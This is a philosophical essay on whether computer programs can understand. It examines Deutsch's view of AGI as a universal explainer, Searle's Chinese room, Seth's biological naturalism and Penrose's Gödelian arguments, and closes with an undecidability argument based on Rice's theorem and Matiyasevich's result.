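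The comparison is a little unfair to Deutsch. The intuition about the vat is safer because everyone has lain still in the dark and thought about something, whereas nobody has met a man who can hold a conversation by following a rulebook. But it supports a more modest conclusion than the one Deutsch draws.

### Building without a theory

Goertzel also objected that people can build a thing without having a theory of it. Deutsch had ridiculed the hope of doing so by comparing it to the hope that a skyscraper will take off once it is tall enough, a line reproduced in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014). But engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of how much work they could get out of heat.

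Evolution produced people who can understand things, and it did so without a theory of understanding. Deutsch considers whether programmers could repeat this by letting apelike programs evolve in a virtual world. He objects that a successful experiment would be the most immoral in history, since nobody knows how to get that result without causing vast suffering. That is a strong reason not to try, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail. On Deutsch's premises, a particle-by-particle simulation of a brain would also understand, whether or not its makers knew why.

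Goertzel therefore seems to be right about building an AGI, but a theory may be more necessary for knowing what we have built. Anyone could see that a steam engine was pumping water out of a mine, whereas people disagree about which signs show that a program understands. Yet Deutsch shares Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one. If they are right, we could recognise a successful program by running it, and would need the theory only to identify one before running it.

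### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch holds that any two universal explainers can in principle understand the same things, though one may be faster or have more memory. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

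The universality of computation gives this argument less support than one might expect, because in Deutsch's view understanding depends on which program a computer runs. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone altered it neuron by neuron. He told Walker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Yet neither the ape nor the washing machine understands quantum theory.

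If a brain can run any program, it can run a program that would understand a particular explanation. But the program now running in somebody's brain may still be unable to learn to understand that explanation. For example, the chip in a washing machine could run a chess program, but the washing program it runs now cannot learn to play chess.

Deutsch argues that a brain can think anything an AGI can, because any universal computer can emulate the computations of any other. But emulating a thought may be different from having it. Someone who follows Levesque's pamphlet can add long numbers without knowing why the method works. With enough time and paper, the same person could work through the program of a much cleverer being and write down an explanation that they couldn't follow. The person, the paper and the program together might understand the explanation, but the person alone would not.

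Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding. He asked Patel to suppose that the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate. Physicists could call it f(x) and study its properties, so they might understand the laws without being able to calculate everything that follows from them. This is a good reply to the worry that uncomputable functions would make physics unintelligible. But if understanding differs from computing, a mind that can compute every computable function isn't guaranteed to understand everything that can be understood.

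A limit on human understanding also needn't be supernatural. If our minds never produce guesses of a certain kind, we will miss any explanation that depends on them, although other beings might find it obvious and might even know why we miss it. Deutsch would ask for a good explanation of why such a limit exists, since he told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible needs one. This is sensible advice for researchers, because people who assume a problem is beyond them will probably stop working on it, but it doesn't prove that there are no limits. Deutsch is more cautious in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he presents as a guess his view that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and only tentatively rejects intermediate levels.

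Deutsch also argues that the missing idea can't be very complicated, because humans have the ability and apes don't, yet their DNA differs so little. A critic in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* found a gap in this argument. Suppose understanding requires four components and chimpanzees already have three. The fourth could be very simple, but a program with only that component would not be a mind.

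### Differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone can in principle understand quantum computing. Patel pointed out that 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a survey of adult literacy, and that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said that they could, apart from a few people with brain damage. He thinks the rest differ from physicists in their software, meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He mentioned an interviewer, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

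Patel then asked about identical twins who grow up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, which he said was about what one would get by testing the same person on two different days. Deutsch answered that researchers can't control for everything. IQ might depend, for instance, on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some sense of "well" that nobody has identified. Adults might treat both twins similarly because of something in the twins' appearance that the adults don't consciously notice.

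Deutsch is right that a correlation doesn't show what causes it, but his alternative is a bad explanation by his own standard. He could change the age, the treatment or the feature of the twins' appearance and the explanation would work just as well, so it is about as easy to vary as the myth of Persephone. He also doesn't need it, because inherited differences in IQ are compatible with universality. His theory allows universal explainers to differ in speed and memory, and he told Patel that software can be genetic without being unchangeable. But it would be misleading to say that someone can understand quantum computing if they would need 500 years to learn it.

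Animals raise the opposite problem, because they sometimes seem to guess and test. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch replied that animals inherit very sophisticated programs for coping with unfamiliar surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit avoids trees it has never seen, and the next wolf would do the same in the same circumstances.

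That last point can't distinguish wolves from people, because Deutsch accepts that a program with general understanding could be completely deterministic, and an exact copy of such a program would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. His other examples are better. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out, and no animal can tell a frightening story about a wolf. But these are facts about what animals can do, so even Deutsch relies largely on behaviour to judge which creatures understand.

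### Deutsch's position since 2012

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the attempt to create AGI had made no progress in six decades. He has since welcomed better AI without treating it as a step towards AGI. The summary of *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence talk in Cambridge, even calls AI the opposite of AGI. He told Walker and Pinker that he didn't want anyone to take ChatGPT away from him, and that he saw no sign of an AGI.

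He has also put more emphasis on motives. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his response to a test that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed. Deutsch says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. This fits his earlier claim that people create their goals as part of the search. His view also makes the history of an idea part of the evidence, since two systems might produce the same explanation when only one chose the problem.

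The University of Oxford's programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists a small-group discussion with Deutsch, "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", for 30 July 2026. The title suggests that he still doesn't expect large language models (LLMs) to become universal explainers.

Deutsch's emphasis on motives is hard to reconcile with his dark-matter example. In 2012 he counted a program that could find a new explanation of dark matter as an AGI, although the customer had chosen the problem. He could reply that no program would succeed unless it could also choose its own problems. But if a program without that ability did explain dark matter, he would have to decide whether creating the explanation was enough to make it an AGI.

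## The view that no program is enough

Behaviourists, most functionalists and Deutsch disagree about which programs could understand anything, but they all agree that some program could. The philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose deny that any program could, for nearly opposite reasons. Searle thinks a computer might behave exactly like someone who understands and still understand nothing. Penrose thinks a computer could not keep behaving that way, because human understanding does something that no computation can reproduce.

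### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored general information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understand stories and help to explain how people do. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are only useful tools for studying the mind.

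Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. Eventually his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories, while the Chinese ones are only squiggles to him.

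The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle's argument goes further than Block's argument about the lookup table, which allows that a better program might be enough for understanding. Searle's applies to any program, because he thinks a person could follow any set of formal rules without learning what the symbols mean. He grants that the room passes the Turing test but denies that running the right program is enough for understanding, so pointing out how well the room converses does not answer him.

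The story supports a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls Searle's "derivation from axioms". Programs are formal, meaning that their rules identify symbols by shape and never by meaning. Minds have content. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather and is true only if it is raining. Form alone is not enough for content, so running a program is not enough for having a mind. Few people would deny the first two premises, so the argument's success depends almost entirely on the third, which the room is meant to persuade us to accept.

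Brains evidently do produce content, and Searle infers that they do it through their physical and chemical causal powers. He thinks anything else that understood Chinese would need equal powers, but not necessarily a human brain. Martians with a different chemistry might have these powers, and so might a machine built from artificial neurons. He accepts that brains run programs, because he thinks nearly everything can be described as running one, but he denies that this is why they understand.

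Searle's example is about knowing what words mean, but it also applies to explanations, because someone who doesn't know what "moon" refers to cannot understand an explanation of the moon's phases. If Searle is right, running a program is not enough to know what words mean, so it is not enough to understand an explanation either.

### Who might understand Chinese

Some of Searle's colleagues at Berkeley replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

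Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for a hamburger. His answer seems to assume that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person does too. But the philosopher Jack Copeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one don't know what a tensor is.

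Searle also considered the suggestion that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they would have little in common, since the English subsystem would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would know only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it turns the right inputs into the right outputs by running a program. He thought that by this standard his stomach might understand something too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

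The philosopher David Cole improved the systems reply by considering how the room would answer personal questions. Suppose people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will reflect memories and opinions that come from the program, not Searle's own height or breakfast. If the program also answers questions in Korean, those answers might reflect a third set of memories and opinions, and might include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a new mind, distinct from Searle's. On this "virtual mind" reply, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no more relevant than a computer chip's.

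The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin thought Searle had not adequately answered this. Penrose sided with Searle. He imagined the room enlarged to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing, and found it very implausible that their work would create an understanding that none of them noticed.

Cole's reply seems to block the inference from "Searle doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing here understands Chinese", but it doesn't show that a second mind exists. Searle is right that perfect answers alone can't show this either, since whether they can is the point in dispute. A functionalist would want to know how the program works, but Searle says almost nothing about that. We know that he matches shapes, but not whether the rules keep track of who ordered the hamburger, what state it was in and why the customer left.

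### Cameras and water pipes

A group at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and movable arms and legs. Most of us learned what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them, so perhaps a robot that dealt with real hamburgers could attach a meaning to the word. Searle pointed out that this proposal already concedes that understanding depends on connections with the world as well as on the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

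Searle's answer is weaker than the concession. Defenders of the robot reply think the symbol for hamburgers gets its meaning from its connection with hamburgers, whether or not the operator knows about the connection. So Searle's ignorance rules out understanding only if the operator is the one who has to understand, which the systems reply denies. Still, if the robot's defenders are right, we can't tell what a program's symbols mean from its text alone. We might be able to tell whether the program could learn what they mean once it was connected to a camera, and that could be enough for general understanding.

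Others at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined replacing the simulated neurons with water pipes. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand Chinese. In his view, such a system copies the formal pattern of the firings but lacks the causal powers that understanding requires.

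But the pipes do more than represent a pattern. Opening one valve sends water to the next, so the parts affect one another in the same arrangement as the neurons, and functionalists think understanding depends on this arrangement. Searle has to say that understanding also requires something else that neurons do, but he doesn't say what it is.

We also can't be sure how much to trust our reaction to the pipes. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill, and observed that a visitor walking around inside would find only parts pushing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see at most some squirts of neurotransmitter. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and found it incredible that together they could understand English, but they would be wrong. Searle could reply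 that each of us knows from our own case that brains understand, whereas nobody knows this about pipes. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the pipes understand.

Searle also argued that a simulation of a thing is not the thing itself. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, and he asked why a simulation of understanding should understand. The comparison works for storms and for milk, another of his examples, but it works less well for arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a pocket calculator produces real totals. We would need to know whether understanding is more like a storm or like arithmetic. Searle would say that even the calculator has no idea that "4" means 4, but this reply again relies on the premise that form is not enough for content.

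### Living matter

Searle thought that minds depend on biology, as photosynthesis and milk production do, a view known as biological naturalism. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a version of it in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a Berggruen Prize in 2025. He argues that consciousness, by which he means having experiences such as tasting coffee, probably depends on being alive. He distinguishes it from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he accepts that current AI systems are arguably intelligent.

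One of Seth's arguments is that brains have no equivalent of the division between software and hardware. For example, the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. Seth infers that a perfect silicon substitute for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism, which he thinks silicon is unsuited to. He uses this argument against Chalmers's thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's brain while doing the same job.

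A functionalist could plausibly reply that the other neurons respond to the signals they receive, so a chip could calculate when a living neuron would have needed to clear its waste and send a signal then. The chip would have no waste to clear, but the rest of the brain might carry on as before. Seth could answer that nobody knows how accurately a chip would have to copy a neuron, or whether such a copy is practical. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will ever replace a brain this way, but not yet a reason to think the waste matters to the mind.

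Seth also argues that much of what brains do may not be computation. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas a living thing has to act in time to survive. His example is the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, which slows the engine down. No part of the governor measures the speed and works out what to do. Some mental processes, plausibly including keeping one's balance, may well work this way. Understanding an explanation seems to depend less on timing, since someone can read half of a proof on Monday and the rest on Tuesday.

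Seth's case that life matters for consciousness starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these predictions are about the body's internal condition and help keep quantities such as heart rate within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are experiences of this regulation, which extends down to the metabolism of individual cells. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that life is necessary for consciousness, but points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, because everything that could play chess was also alive until people built chess-playing machines in the twentieth century.

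Like Searle, Seth argues that simulating a process does not bring it about, but he makes an exception for processes that are themselves computations. This exception makes his version more careful, but it also means that the point about simulation can't show by itself that consciousness isn't a computation. He calls biological naturalism a minority view and doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, especially in machines more brain-like than digital computers.

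Seth lists understanding among the qualities that people are too quick to see in machines, but his arguments are about conscious experience. Even if they are right, they rule out understanding in programs only if understanding requires experience. Searle's later work connects the two, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support the connection.

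The connection between consciousness and general understanding is doubtful. A mathematician in dreamless sleep has no experiences but keeps her capacity to understand new proofs. She may have to be conscious to use that capacity, but that would need a separate argument.

### A sentence that the machine cannot prove

Penrose's argument comes from mathematical logic, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas published an earlier version of it. Both versions begin with formal systems, which have axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The rules are so definite that a machine could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

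In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers. He showed how to construct, for a given system F, an arithmetical sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G(F), it could also prove that G(F) has a proof, because F can check its own proofs. That would amount to proving that G(F) is false, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

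Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes the idea that the mind is a machine. Every arithmetical truth a machine can produce corresponds to a theorem of some formal system. The machine cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence as true, but we can see that it is true by following Gödel's reasoning. If an engineer adds the sentence to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own, and repeating the fix produces a series of such sentences. If the engineer instead adds a rule that supplies the whole series, the machine with that rule still has another Gödel sentence.

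Turing had already objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough. He argued that anyone who thinks a mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and that whichever one they choose, he can find something it cannot do.

A single mathematician could apply the reasoning as follows. Suppose F captures all my ways of establishing mathematical truths, and F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, so G(F) is true. I can see that G(F) is true, but F cannot prove it. Therefore F does not capture all my ways of establishing mathematical truths.

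The weak point is the claim that I can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too, as *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains. But F cannot prove that it is consistent, because Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Unless I can establish that F is consistent, I am in the same position as F. Lucas raised this difficulty himself.

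Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to expect that I could establish that F is sound. If F is the program behind my mathematical ability, it may be as complicated as my brain. Even with a complete printout of F, I might have no idea whether it was consistent, or even that it described me. I could therefore be a sound algorithm and be unable to establish that I am sound.

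In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose first concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This leaves open the possibility that they use one they could not know to be sound. Chalmers accepts the conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it. Penrose then argued that if we were a formal system, we would surely recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. It would take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as hard to understand as the brain.

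Penrose also doubted that an unknowable algorithm of this kind could have evolved. In a reply to his reviewers, Penrose (1996) pointed out that our remote ancestors did not need advanced set theory to survive. He inferred that natural selection must have favoured a general quality of understanding, which he took to be non-computational. It is plausible that selection favoured a general capacity, and Deutsch would agree that people have one rather than a special capacity for set theory. But Deutsch thinks the general capacity is a program, and facts about our ancestors are not evidence against that.

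Some critics deny that human mathematicians are sound. Drew McDermott's review of the book, *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), mentions Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that Kempe's work supplied an important ingredient of the successful proof in 1976. He is interested in what people can establish in principle, with enough time and care. This is a reasonable idealisation, but it makes the argument harder to apply to real people. A mathematician's methods of finding errors might also be an algorithm, and we would then have to ask whether anyone could know that it was sound.

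Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. Feferman reports that he held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) defines the first possibility as the claim that no idealised machine has exactly the same mathematical outputs as an idealised human mind. Lucas and Penrose need some way to rule out the second possibility.

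### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which does not require inspecting F and seeing that it is sound. Most of the book's reviewers overlooked this argument, and Penrose restated it in his reply to them.

Penrose imagines a mathematician who supposes, without claiming to know it, that the formal system F captures every human method of proof. Penrose abbreviates this assumption to "I am F". Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. If the assumption is true, F must be sound, because human methods of proof are sound. F′ must also be sound, since it only adds a true statement to F. Therefore the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just derived G(F′) from "I am F" using human methods. F′ contains that assumption and all those methods, so it should be able to prove G(F′) too. This is a contradiction, and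 Penrose concludes that the mathematician is not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers found this argument much more challenging than the earlier one, but he thinks it leads us to reject the wrong assumption. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about computers. Suppose a reasoner is certain of being consistent, and let H be the sentence "I do not believe H". If the reasoner believed H, they would notice this and have to believe that H was false as well, which would make them inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out and, being certain of their own consistency, concludes that they do not believe H. This conclusion is H itself, so they now believe H after all.

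The result would be the same if this reasoner had a soul or a brain that runs on unknown physics. Chalmers infers that we may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty, which removes a premise that Penrose needs. McCullough drew a similar conclusion, which Sarma (2006) quotes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a logicians' mailing list. He thought Penrose had found a limit on our ability to reason about our own reasoning, but that it does not make computers inferior to us.

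Penrose answered that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it claims only that particular computations will never stop. For example, it could claim that a computer searching for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will search forever. Gödel sentences can be put in this form, but H cannot for a mind that isn't a computer. Penrose described an imaginary oracle that gives the right answer about every such computation, and observed that it could believe itself reliable without contradiction.

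The oracle shows that believing in oneself isn't always paradoxical. However, Penrose's mathematician also has to reason about "I am F" and about the soundness of F′, which is hard to do without broader notions of truth and provability. Logicians who have tried to spell out these notions have mostly found that the argument breaks down. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concludes that the premises are inconsistent if the notions are unrestricted, as they seem to be. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that someone who thinks minds are mechanical can reject. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* similarly finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument.

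Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, gives the most informative result. The paper examines DTK, a formal system for reasoning about truth and about what is provable in principle, including statements about these notions themselves. DTK proves Gödel's either-or conclusion, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Koellner also shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's conclusion, and gives reasons to think that a different plausible theory of truth wouldn't settle either half. If this is right, Gödel's theorem doesn't show whether the mind is more than a machine.

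### What a machine's theorems could show

Penrose might still be right that no computer can match human understanding, even if his argument fails. Searle's view, by contrast, is compatible with a computer that matches all human behaviour. Penrose drew this distinction himself in a list of positions on conscious awareness, which Chalmers quotes. One position, which Searle's view resembles, is that a computer could simulate everything a brain does, but the simulation would not produce awareness. Penrose's own position is that a computer cannot even properly simulate what the brain does.

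Penrose therefore has to reject Deutsch's argument that some program can do whatever a brain does, and he objects to its reliance on known physics. He expects a future theory uniting quantum physics with gravity to include processes that no computer can simulate, and suggests that brains use them in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Chalmers asks why such processes should produce consciousness any more than computation does. That is a fair objection to a theory of experience, but if people can do mathematics that no computer could, unknown physics might help explain how.

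Penrose predicts that sensitive enough questioning will usually expose a computer that lacks genuine understanding. Maudlin, who reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), objected that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, so some program could in principle produce all of it. Penrose replied, much as Shieber later did to Block, that storing answers to every possible question would take far too much space. Maudlin is right that a finite record of someone's behaviour cannot prove that no program could produce it. But Penrose can reasonably ask what programs of a realistic size can do, which we can observe.

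Computers can now do research-level mathematics, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the mood among mathematicians as something like wonder. Penrose never denied that a computer could eventually prove any theorem that follows from standard axioms by trying every possible proof in order. His argument from Gödel concerned the further step of recognising that the axioms themselves are consistent, so the recent results do not directly contradict it.

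Penrose expected a computer's lack of understanding to show, so a computer finding a hard proof in a reasonable time does count against his broader view. Nobody finds such proofs by trying every possibility, because there are far too many. Feferman, who was unconvinced by Penrose's argument but agreed that the mind is not a computer, wrote that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration. He thought machines could not share the understanding this involves. When a computer does find a hard proof, either it has some of this understanding or the work didn't require it.

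Penrose could say that the understanding came from the mathematicians whose work the computer learned from. He argued similarly that a list of correct answers is useful only if whoever compiled it could tell which answers were correct. This explanation works well for a proof that closely follows a published one, but it becomes less convincing as the problems get harder and the proofs less like published ones.

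Searle assumed from the start that the Chinese room's answers were perfect. Even a highly original theorem from a computer therefore wouldn't refute his argument, and a computer's mistakes don't support it. People who cite a chatbot's blunders as evidence for the argument have misread it.

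## Whether understanding can be read from a program without running it

This section assumes that Searle and Penrose are wrong and that some programs can understand things. Deutsch wanted a theory that would identify these programs before anyone ran them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think a theorem from 1953 rules out any general method for doing this. The theorem doesn't apply to every account of understanding, but a small change to its proof gives a result that covers nearly all of them.

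### The halting problem

Anyone can tell by reading them that a program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 will finish, and that one that counts up from 1 until it reaches 0 will run forever. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that can do this for every program. Given the text of any program and any input, it would have to determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program would finish on that input. No such algorithm exists, which follows from work Turing published in 1936.

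*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the usual proof. Suppose such an algorithm exists, and call it Predictor. We could then write another program, Contrary, that takes a program's text as input and uses Predictor to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

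If Contrary runs on its own text and stops, Predictor must have returned "runs forever", which is wrong. If it loops, Predictor must have returned "finishes", which is also wrong. So Predictor gives at least one wrong answer, whatever its method.

If a program finishes, we can find out by running it. But however long we wait, we can't learn this way that a program will never finish.

### Rice's theorem

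The logician Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on a program's input-output function. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do.

A program sums correctly if it returns 1 + 2 + … + n for every n. Suppose some checker could always determine from a program's text whether it sums correctly. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs P on x, and discards the result. If P finishes, the new program then adds the numbers from 1 to n with a loop and returns the total.

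If P finishes on x, the new program may be slow, but its totals are correct. If P never finishes, the new program never reaches the loop and returns nothing. We can write out the new program's text and give it to the checker without running it. The checker's answer about whether it sums correctly would show whether P finishes on x. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

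The proof works for other behavioural properties if we replace the loop with a suitable program. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace the loop with a program that has it, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If a program that never returns anything has the property, as with "never returns 5,050", we replace the loop with a program that lacks it, such as one that computes n(n+1)/2. The checker's answers then have the opposite meaning, but they would still solve the halting problem.

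Building a neural network instead of writing ordinary code doesn't help either. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that Rice's theorem also holds for networks that feed their own results back in as inputs, at least when those networks are idealised.

### Process properties

Rice's theorem applies to understanding if understanding is just the ability to give good answers, however slowly, because that ability is behavioural. But if Block is right that the inner steps matter, understanding is a property of the process, and the theorem doesn't directly apply.

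Many process properties are easy to decide. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which we can decide by running it for seven steps.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that intelligence is probably a process property because it depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as impressive, but people would have thought it less intelligent. Fox therefore rejects Alfonseca and colleagues' (2021) use of Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox thinks nobody has proved whether such an algorithm exists.

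Fox is right that the theorem doesn't settle the matter, but process properties can be undecidable too. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, adapted Rice's argument to running times. He showed, for example, that no algorithm can decide whether a program has polynomial complexity, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, extended the approach to any process property that meets certain conditions. One condition is roughly that a single universal program can imitate every other program without changing the feature of interest.

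It is hard to check whether understanding meets such conditions without a definition of it. But a more direct argument requires very few assumptions about what understanding is.

### A program that searches before it understands

One step in the proof of Rice's theorem fails for understanding, because P can be any program, including one that understands things. The new program would then understand things while running P, even if P never finished. This doesn't matter for a behavioural property, because the new program throws P's result away. For a process property, we need to replace P with a program that clearly understands nothing but may or may not finish.

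One example is a simple program that searches for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation, which involves only adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers and unknowns. The program tries every combination of whole numbers in turn, starting with the smallest, and stops if one works. It stops for x^2 − 2y^2 = 7, which has the solution x = 3, y = 1, but runs forever for 4x − 6y = 1, which has no solution because the left side is always even.

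In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. He built on work by Martin Davis, Julia Robinson and Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who also proposed machine functionalism. Therefore no algorithm can tell, for every equation, whether a program that searches until it finds a whole-number solution would ever stop.

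Let U be any program that understands things when it runs. For each polynomial equation with integer coefficients, we can write a program that searches for an integer solution and starts U if it finds one. If the equation has a solution, this program will eventually understand whatever U understands. Otherwise it will multiply and compare numbers forever without understanding anything. An algorithm that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever understand anything could therefore determine which of these equations have solutions. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do that, so no algorithm can determine which programs would come to understand.

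The equation x^3 + y^3 + z^3 = 42 shows how hard an individual case can be. Until 2019 nobody knew whether it had an integer solution, so nobody could tell whether the program that begins by searching for one would ever understand anything. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland then found a solution in which each number has 17 digits. The program would therefore eventually understand, but only after trying more than 10^50 combinations.

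This argument assumes that some program understands. If Searle or Penrose is right, none does, and sorting is easy because the answer is always "no". It also assumes that the search doesn't understand anything, which few people would dispute. Finally, it assumes that U can still understand after a long delay. Most accounts of understanding allow this, since nothing in U has changed, but an account that required a system to explain something within a year of being switched on would rule U out if the search took a thousand years.

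The text of every one of these programs contains U, so a reader who recognised U could see that they all contain a program that understands. But Deutsch's question is about running programs, and a program whose search never ends never runs U.

The objection does show, however, that the undecidability doesn't make understanding especially mysterious. A good theory of understanding might let us recognise U immediately and correctly dismiss the search. The theory would then have done all we could ask of it, and the only remaining question would be about whole numbers. We could raise the same question about a program that plays chess by putting the same search in front of it.

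### Definitions, proofs and cautious checkers

None of this prevents anyone from defining understanding. Halting, for example, has a clear one-line definition, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

People can also prove things about particular programs without running them. For example, the program for 4x − 6y = 1 will never understand anything, and the one for x^2 − 2y^2 = 7 will start U after a short search. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem is about sorting every program, not about any particular one. For any single program, either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which.

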